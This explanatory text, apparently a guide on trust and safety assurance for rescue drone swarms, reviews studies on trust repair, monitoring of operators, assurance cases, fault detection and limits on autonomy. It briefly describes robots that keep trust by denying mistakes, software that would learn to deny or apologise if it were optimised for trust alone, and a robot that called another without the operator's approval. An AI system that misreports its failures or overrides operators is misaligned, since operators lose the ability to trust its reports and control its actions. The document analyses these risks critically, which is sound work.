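Only the last two results differed significantly from the result with no message, so the effect of an empty reason remains uncertain. The most persuasive message was not a much better reason than the empty one, because both exits were equally far away and people could not check what the robot claimed to know. In a second experiment, a longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7 seconds to the evacuation.

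A label such as "clear, 93% confident" has the same weakness, because the operator can only accept or reject it. A report such as "two passes, attic windows not visible" is more useful, because an operator who knows that people in this town climb into their attics can see why the street may not be clear.

### Warnings when trust drifts

Software can also compare how often the operator accepts the swarm's recommendations with how often the swarm is right, and show a warning when the two rates diverge. Researchers call such messages trust calibration cues.

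Perkins and colleagues tested a robot's warnings, apologies and promises in an online game in which a person and the robot searched a simulated building. After each of ten rounds, players decided whether to use the robot's results without having seen them. In one version the robot gained points in every round, but after the third round it began to warn that it would not identify targets accurately in the next one. The number of players who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13. In another version the robot lost points in every round, but it apologised and promised to improve, and the number who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18.

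Perkins and colleagues conclude that the messages work, because trust moved in the intended direction regardless of how well the robot did. This also makes the messages dangerous, since in both versions the message was misleading and moved players away from the better choice. Players began to ignore the messages after two rounds, so the effect did not last. The results were preliminary, and the researchers reported no significance tests.

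A general warning to be careful may make the operator reject good recommendations along with bad ones. Suppose it leads them to reject 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, as in the transparency example, but also 24 of the 80 right ones instead of 4. They then make 56 + 12 = 68 correct decisions, and the drones search 20 more streets again unnecessarily. A rescue service might accept the extra searches to avoid missing someone, but it would be better off if the operator rejected the same 12 wrong recommendations and fewer right ones.

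The software can warn operators when errors are more likely, but it cannot point out which recommendations are wrong, because if it could identify them it would not make them. A warning such as "heavy rain: drones 4 to 7 often miss people in these conditions" helps the operator see which drones to doubt, and it can disappear when the rain stops. A team should base these warnings on test results and keep them rare enough that operators still read them.

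### Practice with planted failures

A team that plants errors in exercises to measure correct rejections can also use them to train the operator. These errors give the operator direct experience of how the swarm fails, which a manual can't provide, and they can include failures that leave no obvious trace.

There is little evidence that this improves decisions. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found that nearly all the people who had done five practice trials with an unreliable robot began the main task with low trust. The researchers suggest that failures during practice were partly responsible, but they did not test this. Lower trust also does not make anyone better at spotting errors.

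The staged fire is a more serious warning because half of the 26 volunteers in the main trial had watched the robot perform badly minutes earlier and followed it anyway. An operator who catches a planted error when things are quiet may miss the same error when people are calling from rooftops. In some exercises, trainers should therefore plant the failure at the busiest moment, while the radio is on and requests are waiting. Virtual and real evacuations matched closely, which suggests that a team could do some of this in virtual reality, although that comparison tested evacuees, not operators.

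Operators should know that exercises contain planted errors. Otherwise, when they find one, they may suspect the supplier or each other. After each exercise, they should identify what on the screen could have revealed each error. If nothing could have, the operator was not at fault and the display needs fixing.

### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, an operator may stop using a swarm that still works well enough to help. Researchers have tried to prevent this with messages from the robot. Mangalindan and colleagues compared four kinds in a simulated hospital, using data from 16 people who each decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. The researchers then fitted a model in which trust was either high or low, and estimated how each event changed it:

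| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial preserved trust best, apparently because people blamed something other than the robot. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using it to hide a real mistake. Of the messages, the long explanation, which said what had gone wrong and what staff were doing about it, restored lost trust most often, but a single successful delivery restored it about twice as often.

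People in this experiment probably should not have regained their trust. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending the robot alone was worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Steering it earned 30. On points alone, the robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be the better choice, so a message that restored trust nudged people towards the lower-scoring option. A rescue team should check how well the swarm is working before it tries to restore trust in it.

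Words may also fail to correct trust when a robot has overstepped its authority. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) had 30 people each lead two robots in a simulated rescue. RescueBot searched by itself, while HelperBot followed the person, who decided when it should help RescueBot. About four minutes in, RescueBot called HelperBot over without asking the person.

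RescueBot then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let them stop it from calling on HelperBot. Nine of these 15 people used the button. The average trust score across all 15 still fell, from 62 just after the violation to 55 at the end. In the group that received only the promise, it fell from 60 to 59. The difference between the groups was not significant.

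Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of what had happened. It also gave them one more thing to manage. Other problems make the result hard to interpret. The simulation slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and participants complained about slow robots and confusing messages. One wrote that the robots had "only followed what they were told", so apparently not everyone noticed the violation. Both groups received the promise, so the experiment cannot show whether promising was better than making no promise.

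Messages meant to repair trust have limits, even when they work at first. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored how trustworthy people found a robot after it had violated their trust three times.

If drones in the flooded town leave a district without approval, the operator needs to know which streets they left, why they left, and whether it could happen again. The team should withdraw the swarm's authority to move between districts until someone has found the cause, even if the software reports that it won't happen again. The operator can then let one group move under supervision, and extend that to the others if it goes well.

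### Swarms that adapt to the operator

The remedies so far try to change the operator's trust, but a swarm can also change its own behaviour in response to that trust. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, describe Trust-R, a method that reduces the influence of drones that people distrust.

Drones in a flock often set their speed and direction to the average of their own and their neighbours', so one faulty drone can pull the others off course. Trust-R replaces this with a weighted average. For drones i and j at close range, the quality of the link between them is

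**f = η(gᵢ + gⱼ)/2**

where g is the trust placed in each drone and η is a factor for weakening the influence of faulty ones. Quality falls with distance and reaches zero at the edge of radio range. Each drone then weights its neighbours by the quality of their links.

Suppose a healthy drone has one healthy neighbour on the right heading and one faulty neighbour 30 degrees off. A plain average of the three headings puts the first drone 10 degrees off course. If trust is 0.9 in each healthy drone and 0.1 in the faulty one, and η is 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the error falls to 6.5 degrees. The faulty drone still has a lot of influence because half of its link's quality comes from trust in the healthy drone. If η is 0.2 on that link, the faulty drone's weight drops to 0.1 and the error to 1.6 degrees.

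Pang and Liu tested the method with six simulated drones, one of which had a weak motor. There were eight situations, combining two tasks, two levels of damage, and flight with or without Trust-R. In one task the drones moved from one inspection to the next, and in the other they broke off an inspection to go to a car accident. Fifty volunteers watched videos of the flights online and rated their trust from 1 to 5:

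| | Usual averaging | Trust-R |
|---|---|---|
| Next inspection: distance from target | 20.6 m | 2.0 m |
| Next inspection: mean trust | 1.94 | 3.83 |
| Car accident: distance from target | 9.8 m | 3.2 m |
| Car accident: mean trust | 2.18 | 4.08 |

Trust rose here because the swarm flew better, so the increase was at least partly deserved. But the volunteers' ratings did not affect how the drones flew. Pang and Liu took the formula's trust levels from an earlier study, so the experiment did not test the full loop in which an operator's distrust corrects a swarm in flight.

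That loop could easily go wrong. In the first task, only 11% of volunteers picked out the faulty drone from the usual flight, and another 51% identified the small group it was in. Yet on average they rated finding it as fairly easy. If an operator blamed a healthy drone, Trust-R would reduce that drone's influence. A drone with a fogged camera would keep its full influence as long as it flew straight.

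The University of Southampton's *FAST-PI* project plans to adapt how much a drone swarm may do alone. Operators would use the swarm to look for disaster casualties while sensors pick up error-related potentials, which are brain signals that occur when a person perceives something going wrong. The researchers want to use these signals to estimate trust. Higher trust would give the swarm more autonomy, and lower trust would let the operator step in and fly drones by hand. The swarm would also adjust how it presents explanations. The university lists no research outputs for the project yet, so its effect on a search is unknown.

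### Objections and the designers' replies

A swarm designed to raise trust may do so without becoming more reliable. The delivery robot preserved trust best by denying its mistakes, and the robot in Perkins and colleagues' game gained trust with an apology while it lost points in every round. Software trained on such results with trust as its only goal would learn to deny its mistakes or apologize for them.

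Designers can reply that they want trust to match performance, which sometimes means lowering it. After the staged fire, Ayanna Howard, one of the researchers, said that robots in situations that evoke trust should also be able to reduce it when it could harm people. Pang and Liu propose repairing the robots' behaviour and letting trust follow. Perkins and colleagues add that some apparent distrust is frustration or distraction, and that in those cases a robot should not try to change the person's trust. These aims are sound, but they depend on knowing how reliable the swarm is. A team should measure this with tests that the swarm cannot influence, and should prevent the software from showing the operator unchecked claims.

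Another objection is that an operator's trust is no evidence that more autonomy is safe. In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, average trust was highest, at 73.2, in a scenario with an unreliable robot where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The scenario with the lowest trust, 38.2, had the highest productivity. Because the people were simulated too, these results only illustrate how far trust and performance can diverge, but the staged fire and the image experiment suggest the same.

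The problem is especially clear in FAST-PI's plan, because an error-related potential occurs only when the operator perceives an error. If a drone with a fogged camera flies over a family, the operator sees an empty street and produces no error signal. The system could treat the missing signal as trust and let the swarm do more alone. The operator would then see fewer of the swarm's decisions, perceive fewer errors, and appear to trust it more.

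FAST-PI's plan also returns control to a distrustful operator, and this half of the plan is easier to defend. A sign of distrust is a reasonable cue to offer the operator control, although having to fly drones by hand may not help someone who is already overloaded. Signs of trust should not widen the swarm's authority during a mission. Test results can justify wider authority, and the operator can approve it before the mission.

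Monitoring the operator's body raises objections of its own. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review written within a Dutch project that is itself exploring such monitoring for drone swarms, sets out four:

- **Surveillance.** An employer could reuse readings collected to prevent overload when deciding on promotion, discipline or fitness for duty. Longo calls this function creep. Operators may also find it hard to refuse when the request comes from their superiors.
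- **One-sided transparency.** The system reads the operator more and more closely, while the operator may not know why the swarm has just taken over a task.
- **Loss of skill.** If the swarm takes over whenever a case is hard, operators get less practice at the judgements for which they remain responsible.
- **Misreading.** A model trained on people with typical patterns of attention may misinterpret a neurodivergent operator, and lead to closer supervision or an unfair judgement of their fitness.

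Monitoring might catch overload or fatigue before the operator makes a serious mistake, and Longo acknowledges studies in aviation and other fields that suggest it can help. He proposes safeguards rather than a ban. He argues that operators should be able to see when and why autonomy changes, and contest or override the change, and that organisations should set clear rules on consent, privacy and what the data are for. Longo also argues that neither kind of measure is enough alone. Operators who understand every change in autonomy could still be denied a promotion because of past heart-rate data, while a strict data policy would still leave them without an explanation of why the swarm took over.

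These objections mostly concern what could happen. Longo's review gathers arguments and earlier research, but does not measure how often employers misuse such data or how much skill operators lose. A rescue team can make a choice without knowing either, because unanswered requests and slow replies already give it rough signs of overload without sensors. A team that still wants body sensors should first show in exercises that they add information beyond those signs for its own operators, including any with unusual readings. It should keep the readings from managers and delete them after the shift, and operators who decline to wear a sensor should still be able to do the job.

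## Testing whether the swarm deserves trust

A team can correct an operator's trust only if it knows how reliable the swarm is. It can start by testing whether each drone can hold its height, avoid a wall and recognise a warm shape. These tests are necessary, but the swarm can still fail even if all 20 drones pass them.

### Why testing each robot is not enough

Some failures occur only in a group, so no test of a single robot can reveal them. Suppose a robot wanders around a room and spends 10% of its time in front of the fire exit. One robot blocks nobody, because people can step round it, but two may be enough to block the exit. If five such robots move independently, two or more are in front of the exit about 8% of the time.

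Interactions between robots make the group even harder to predict. A robot that correctly swerves around a neighbour may end up in front of the exit, or make a third robot swerve. The number of robots also matters, as the simulated flock described earlier showed, so a successful test with 10 drones does not establish how 20 will behave.

According to the ATSB, the crew of the Melbourne drone show set out ten of the 500 aircraft for a test the night before, mainly to check for radio interference. The wind was well above the aircraft's limit, so they cut the test to a short hover at 10 metres. The aircraft managed this, and the ground station recorded little interference at the launch site. The test could not show how 500 aircraft would behave in strong wind over the harbour.

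*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar gap in the international safety standards for service and industrial robots, which cover individual robots but not safety at the level of the swarm. The usual engineering process moves from requirements to design, then to building and testing. It suits a machine whose engineers can trace each requirement to a part, but they cannot trace a requirement for emergent behaviour to any one part of a swarm.

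### The six stages of AERoS

AERoS is a process for building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from guidance on machine learning. Their example is a public cloakroom where robots collect, store and return jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 people. At every stage, the developers add their evidence to a diagram that links each safety claim to its support:

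1. **Scope.** The developers describe the robots, the place and the group behaviour they want. They then list hazards, such as robots blocking an important route, and trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours. The evidence is a set of safety requirements for the whole swarm.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developers turn the hazards into measurable limits for normal operation, for operation with some faults, and for the worst case they would accept. The evidence is the list of limits and a check that they make sense. For the cloakroom, a safety engineer reviewed the limits, and the researchers tried nearly all of them in a simulated copy of their laboratory.
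3. **Data.** The developers decide what the tests must cover, what to measure and what information each robot may use. Cloakroom tests have to include sloping floors and communication failures, and robots can exchange data only within 5 metres. The evidence is a description of the test environments and measures, with a log of assumptions.
4. **Behaviour design.** The developers write or evolve the rules for individual robots and test whether the group does its job. They might cap the robots' speed to limit collisions, for example. The evidence is the test results and a log of the reasons for each design choice.
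5. **Verification.** The developers check the finished rules against the limits from stage 2. A simulation or physical test suits a faulty wheel, whose motion is hard to describe mathematically, while a mathematical model suits the question of how long robots stand still. The evidence is a log of which limits the swarm met.
6. **Deployment.** The developers put the rules on the real robots, write down how they expect reality to differ from the tests, and test again in realistic conditions with a way to shut down the whole swarm. For the cloakroom, this could be a closed storage area where robots cannot get in the way of emergency services. The evidence is the results and the log of expected differences.

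Developers who find a problem at one stage go back to an earlier one. The limits for the cloakroom show how specific the requirements can be:

| Concern | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one a day at over 0.5 metres per second, with no faults |
| Lost communication | Less than a 0.1% increase in such collisions when 10% of robots cannot communicate |
| Standing still | Fewer than 10% of robots motionless for over 10 seconds outside the delivery area |
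| Speed near visitors | Below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor |
| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five ask for help at once |

The last row is especially useful for a rescue team because it makes the operator's workload part of the safety argument. But the limit for lost communication is almost impossible to check with real robots. If the swarm has fewer than one serious collision a day, a 0.1% increase is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. A team should set limits that it has the resources to test.

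Abeywickrama and colleagues give examples for each of the six stages, but acknowledge that a complete worked example is still to come. They don't cover robots that learn during use. A team can also complete all six stages and still miss a hazard that nobody identified in the first stage. For the flooded town, the list of hazards should include drones gathering where a helicopter needs to land, and a whole group of drones leaving a district at once to change batteries.

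### What models, simulations and real robots can show

In the fifth stage, developers choose between methods with different weaknesses. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied several of these methods to the same cloakroom swarm and compared the results, which they call a corroborative approach. Developers can be more confident in a result if the methods agree. If they disagree, at least one method rests on a wrong assumption.

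A model checker is a program that examines every sequence of events allowed by a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the swarm. It can prove that the modelled swarm never breaks a rule, calculate the chance that it will, or produce a sequence of events in which it does. But these results hold only for the model, which has to be simple because the number of possible combinations of states grows quickly with the number of robots. For example, a cloakroom robot can be searching for a carrier (a platform that holds the jackets), picking one up or dropping one off, and it can be avoiding a collision during any of these, which makes six states. Five robots can be in 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of states, and 20 robots in about 3.7 million billion.

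Abeywickrama and colleagues counted only how many robots were in each state, which reduces the number of possible combinations for 20 robots to 53,130. The model also requires the probability of each change of state. If Pₐ is the chance that a searching robot has to avoid something and Pₛ is the chance that it otherwise finds a carrier, the robot starts picking up a carrier with probability (1 − Pₐ)Pₛ. With values of 0.2 and 0.1, that is 8% per step. The researchers set up their models with simulation data, so an error in the simulation carries over into the model.

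Simulations can cover many more missions than a team could run with real robots, including dangerous ones, but they include only the physics and faults that somebody programmed. The researchers used a simple simulation that treated carriers as circles and assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly. They also used a detailed one that included friction, collisions and sensor noise, and ran the same code as the real robots.

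Physical trials include effects that nobody thought to program into a simulation. But they are expensive, so researchers usually run only a few, and a rare failure may never appear.

### The fire exit case study

The cloakroom in the study was 3.7 metres square and held five robots and three carriers. A red zone covered the floor in front of the fire exit, with an amber zone around it. No robot was allowed in the red zone, and no more than one at a time was allowed in the amber zone. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in the simple simulation, 10 in the detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

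Every method showed robots breaking the fire exit rule. In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 time steps, or 7%. The detailed simulation and the real robots gave much higher figures:

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
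| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The agreement that robots broke the rule is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because almost any method would have found the violation. The robots moved at random while searching and had no instruction to avoid the exit, which the researchers had marked with tape only for people to see. The red zone covered about 11% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly at random, at least one would be in it for roughly 91 of the 200 seconds. A harder test would be whether the methods agree about a swarm designed to keep the exit clear.

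The difference between simulation and reality in how long robots spent in the amber and red zones is more informative. It was largest for the time with more than one robot in the amber zone, which was four times as long in reality as in the simulation. This measure also depends most on the group. If the rule had allowed a robot in the red zone for up to 60 seconds, the simulated swarm would have passed and the real one would have failed.

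Abeywickrama and colleagues did not resolve this disagreement, though they had expected differences because the robots move at random and small errors in the simulation add up over a trial. Averaging over many more trials might narrow the gap, but they considered that many physical tests too expensive. The measurements were also incomplete because the tracking cameras could lose a robot under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds. The simulated figures are slightly inconsistent too. The researchers counted robots in the red zone as in the amber zone too, yet the two amber times add up to only 42 seconds, less than the 46 seconds for the red zone.

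To fix the swarm, they propose placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit, adding a rule that makes robots avoid it, and then repeating the same tests.

Comparing the methods revealed other problems. In the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their work. Each robot behaved correctly, but the group could get stuck with robots making way for one another. The engineers checking the models also noticed that an early version of the simulation had no separate step for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

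A rescue team could make a similar comparison before relying on its simulator. It could fly the swarm over empty ground and compare the drones' spacing, coverage and battery use with the simulator's predictions. It should also check that its limits suit the number of drones in the test. For example, the cloakroom limit requires fewer than 10% of robots to be standing still, but a single stationary robot in a swarm of five is 20%.

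### How many clean missions a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that the swarm has a dangerous failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions, and points to a record of missions without one. If the chance of a dangerous failure is p on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

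(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n.**

| Clean missions | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

(The first figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is very small.) The supplier therefore needs about 3,000 missions without a dangerous failure to support the claim. At one mission a week, that would take almost 58 years. If one dangerous failure occurs, the total rises to about 4,700. If the supplier then changes the software to prevent another, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier missions tested a different swarm.

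The missions also have to be independent and similar to those the claim covers. Ten flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather, crew and settings, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent missions. Twenty drones flying together count as one mission. Completing 3,000 missions without failure in dry weather provides little evidence of how the swarm will perform in heavy rain.

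A team can learn more from each test mission by testing a known danger directly. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1 mission in 50. If the swarm completes about 60 test missions in such gusts without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on its failure rate in gusts is 5%, so gusts cause a dangerous failure in at most 0.05/50, or 1 in 1,000, of all missions. This takes 60 difficult missions instead of 3,000 ordinary ones. But the result covers only gusts, and the team has to know how common they are. Other hazards need their own tests, and the failure rates from all the hazards add up.

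It is tempting to make up the numbers with simulated missions. The problem is easier to see if we split the real failure rate into two parts:

**p = s + g**

Here s is the rate of failures from causes that the simulator includes, and g is the rate from causes that it leaves out. A million clean simulated missions could show that s is below 3 in a million if the simulator represents those causes accurately, which the cloakroom results give reason to doubt. They don't measure g. If the team also has 30 clean real missions, p could still be as high as 10%. Combining the two records would give a limit of 3 in a million, which is more than 30,000 times too low.

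Simulated missions are better for finding failures than for proving there are none. A team can run thousands overnight with different winds, lost links and failed drones, then repeat the worst cases with real drones. The team can also use simulation to compare two versions of the swarm's rules, although a small difference in the results may not carry over to real flights.

### Detecting a failing drone

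Tests before a mission show how the drones perform in their condition at the time. During the mission, propellers chip, cameras fog up and links fail. Operators cannot reliably notice these problems, so the swarm's software should look for them too.

*BayesCPF* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2025) describes several earlier approaches. One used a neural network to recognise faulty behaviour. Another, inspired by the immune system, looked for robots that behave differently from the rest. Others also diagnosed the fault, and in one the faulty robot detected the problem itself and was then kept apart from the other robots.

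Software can compare drones with each other to spot one that may be faulty, without needing a list of every possible fault. Suppose most drones in the flooded town report a warm shape every 3 minutes on average, and drone 7 has reported none for 20 minutes. If its streets were like the others', the chance of a gap that long would be about 1 in 800. Its camera could be fogged, or everyone could have left those streets. To check, the software could send another drone over one of the same streets and compare what the two cameras detect.

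This method depends on most drones being healthy. If rain has blurred every thermal camera, drone 7 looks normal because the others are missing people too.

### Drones that correct for their own worn sensors

If a drone can measure how unreliable its sensor has become, it can correct for the errors and keep working. Chin and Pinciroli designed BayesCPF for a swarm in which every robot's sensor is getting worse. Their robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate what share of the tiles are black. Drones estimating what share of a town's roads are flooded would face a similar task.

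If the true share is f and a sensor is right with probability b, the share of readings that come out black is

**q = bf + (1 − b)(1 − f).**

A robot that knows b can work backwards:

**f = (q + b − 1)/(2b − 1).**

Suppose 80% of the roads are flooded and a drone's sensor has worn from 90% accuracy to 70%. The drone will report water on 62% of roads. If it still corrects for an accuracy of 90%, it will estimate that 65% are flooded. If it uses the current accuracy of 70%, it will get the correct figure of 80%. At 50% accuracy, the sensor is no better than a coin toss, and the correction formula fails because it divides by zero.

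The difficulty is that a robot needs b to work out f, and f to work out b. BayesCPF alternates between the two:

1. Each robot estimates f from its recent readings, using the accuracy it currently assumes for its sensor.
2. It averages this estimate with those of nearby robots, giving more weight to the more confident ones.
3. It lowers its assumed accuracy slightly to allow for wear.
4. It compares the number of black tiles it has seen with the number it should have seen, and adjusts its assumed accuracy to reduce the difference. For this step, it uses an average of its past estimates of f that gives the older ones more weight.

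The method gives the older estimates more weight because its designers expect robots to start a mission with well-calibrated sensors. This weighting lets the method work even when all the sensors are wearing out, but also makes it depend on that first calibration.

Chin and Pinciroli tested this with 15 simulated robots, running 30 trials of 100 minutes for each combination of settings. When the robots started with the correct value for their sensors' accuracy, their estimates as the sensors wore out were nearly as good as those of robots given the correct value throughout. Assuming a rate of wear 50% too high or too low made little difference. Starting with the wrong value for accuracy generally made the estimates clearly worse. The task was also harder when black and white tiles were almost equally common.

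The estimates were useless once accuracy had fallen to 50%. They were much better when accuracy stopped falling at 70%, even though the robots had no information that the wear had stopped.

The researchers then ran four trials of about 33 minutes for each setting on six real robots. Software imitated sensor wear by reversing a growing share of the readings. Errors were noticeably higher than in simulation. Chin and Pinciroli suggest several reasons, including faster wear, fewer robots, corrupted messages and an uneven floor pattern. In every physical experiment, the robots' assumed sensor accuracy eventually fell to 50%, at which point they treated the readings as worthless, although the true accuracy never went below 70%.

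The method suits some rescue tasks better than others. It assumes that the true share stays constant, but floodwater rises and people move, and the researchers leave changing environments to future work. It also assumes that a sensor is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, but a fogged thermal camera will miss people much more often than it will report people who aren't there. For the flooded town, a simpler safeguard is to have each drone point its camera at a heated panel of known temperature in the car park whenever it returns for a battery. This checks the sensor without relying on any of the drone's other estimates.

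### Drones that send false data

A drone that is faulty or has been tampered with can also harm the search by sending wrong information to its neighbours. Averaging gives such a drone a lot of influence. If four drones measure the water in a street at 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and a fifth reports 9 metres, the mean is 2.7 metres, but the median, or middle value, is 1.1. The median stays reasonable as long as most reports are accurate, but three false reports out of five can shift it to any value.

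BayesCPF was not designed for dishonest neighbours, and its weighting could make the problem worse because the formula doesn't limit the confidence a neighbour can report. Suppose three drones each estimate that 30% of roads are flooded, with a confidence of 10, and a fourth reports 90%, with a confidence of 970. The weighted average is then 88%.

According to Chin and Pinciroli, other researchers have used blockchains, shared records that are hard to alter, to make swarms more resistant to malicious robots, but blockchains need a lot of computing power. A rescue team can start with simpler measures. The drones should accept only messages with a valid digital signature, so that an outsider cannot pose as ten drones. A signature does not help if the drone sending the message has a broken sensor, so the drones should also limit how much any one of them can change a shared map, and a second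 drone should check a street before anyone acts on a surprising report.

### When one cause affects every drone

Spare drones protect a search against separate failures. Suppose four drones cover a district and each has a 1% chance of failing during the mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that radio interference disables every drone in 1 mission in 500. With c for the chance of a shared failure, p for the chance that one drone fails separately and n for the number of drones, the chance of losing them all is

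**c + (1 − c)pⁿ.**

This comes to about 1 in 500. A fifth drone hardly helps, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already small.

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones flying over Cockle Bay in Sydney came down, 83 in the harbour and six on land or structures, according to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (2026). Nobody was hurt. If each drone had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a show of this size would lose one drone on average, and ten or more in only about one show in 9 million. Losing 89 is therefore strong evidence of a shared cause, and it shows how large a shared failure can be.

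There is no official finding yet on that cause. The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio environment after take-off, which it said made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered their automatic failsafe (DroneXL, 2026). ATSB (2026) expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026, and searches in early December found no final report.

Nelson (2026) reports in *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* that the organisers first cancelled two nights of shows and later all the remaining ones. New drones alone would not have solved the problem, because they would have flown in the same radio environment.

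Scripted light-show drones do not react to each other, so the Sydney failure is not evidence about emergent behaviour. But a swarm's drones can share weaknesses if they depend on the same satellite signals, radio band or software. If satellite positions become unreliable, drones that work out their spacing from reported positions could all be misled together, while drones that measure the distance to their neighbours with cameras might stay apart. In a swarm, one drone's error can also spread to others.

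In Melbourne, the wind is known to be the shared cause of the losses. The ATSB also found that failsafe modes sent most of the lost aircraft down into the water. The operator has since added single-aircraft test flights to measure the wind in the show area, and several points during the launch at which the crew can stop.

A rescue team should test shared causes on the whole swarm at once:

| Shared cause | Possible result | Test |
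|---|---|---|
| Gusts at search height | Every drone drifts | Send up one drone first and compare the wind with the limit |
| Rain on thermal cameras | Every drone misses people | Have volunteers hide during a wet exercise |
| Bad satellite positions | Drones search the wrong streets or collide | Give all the drones false positions in simulation, then turn off their satellite receivers over empty ground |
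| A faulty software update | Every drone makes the same mistake | Update four drones and fly them separately first |
| The failsafe itself | All the drones land or return together | Trigger it on every drone over empty ground |

The failsafe is easy to overlook because it works well for a single drone. Mejias and Roberts argue that an aircraft in trouble has to assess its surroundings, choose the lowest-risk landing place, even if it isn't the closest, and get there safely. If twenty drones each do this, they may all choose the same place. In the flooded town, the team should therefore give each drone its own landing spot and its own height for flying there, and mark these on the map before launch.

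## Deciding when the swarm may act alone

After testing its swarm, a team still has to decide what the drones may do without human approval. Each permission should cover one action under stated conditions. Drones that choose their own routes well in a light breeze may choose badly in a gale, and may be unable to judge whether a person on a roof is injured.

For example, "drones may replan their routes" is too loose and could be replaced with "drones may choose the order of their streets within the marked area, above 40 metres, until dusk, in wind below 8 metres per second and with a good satellite position". Abeywickrama and colleagues set similar limits for their cloakroom robots, which may work only on dry floors that slope by no more than 20 degrees, and only where people carry devices that send their location to the robots. People stranded by a flood carry no such devices, so safety evidence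 that depended on the devices would not apply to a flood rescue.

Success in one setting can be a poor guide to another, as the Triage Challenge illustrates. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this three-year competition for robots that find and assess casualties. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the scores from September 2025, when teams faced one scenario called C130 and another at night:

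| Team | C130 scenario | Night scenario |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 (1st) | 192 (4th) |
| RoboScout | 383 (2nd) | 247 (3rd) |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 (4th) | 279 (1st) |
| UAS-DTU | 109 (6th) | 278 (2nd) |

The teams' order changed a great deal between the two scenarios, although the scenarios may not have offered the same number of points. A year earlier, the team with the best score in the second of three runs scored zero in the other two. With so few runs, some of this is luck, but a rescue service that had watched only one run could have bought the wrong robots.

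### Five tests for a permission

Before the drones may take an action alone, it should pass five tests:

1. The team has evidence from these conditions.
2. Someone can undo an error, or the team can contain it.
3. Asking would cost more than it gains.
4. The drones can detect that they have left the tested conditions.
5. A named person answers for the result.

If an action fails any of these, the operator should decide. If the action also can't wait for the operator, someone has to make the decision before launch, as with the choice of landing areas for drones with failing batteries.

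How much evidence the first test needs depends on the harm a failure could cause. By the calculation given earlier, thirty missions without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%. That rate may be acceptable for choosing the order of streets, where a failure wastes battery, but it is far too high for dropping objects close to people.

The second test is more complicated for a swarm than for a single robot. One drone that descends for a closer look can climb again, but if all 20 descend at once, no drone is left above the roofs to relay messages. A permission should therefore also limit how many drones can use it at once. Drones that are out of contact can't check how many others are using it, so the safest way to enforce the limit is to assign the permission before launch, for example to one drone in each group of four.

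The third test is the ask-or-act rule, with the operator's real response time in it.

Teams could easily skip the fourth test, though it may matter more than further improvements to the drones. Suppose a drone wrongly reports "nobody seen" in 1% of streets under tested conditions and in 30% of streets in heavy rain, which it was never tested in. If one street in ten has heavy rain, the overall error rate is

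0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = **3.9%.**

Halving the error rate in good weather only reduces the overall error rate from 3.9% to 3.45%. If the drone instead detects heavy rain nine times out of ten and passes those streets to the operator, its own errors fall to 0.9% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.2% of all streets. The operator then handles 9% of the streets, plus any false alarms about rain. A drone can measure wind and battery level fairly directly, but it is harder for it to detect that its own camera has fogged.

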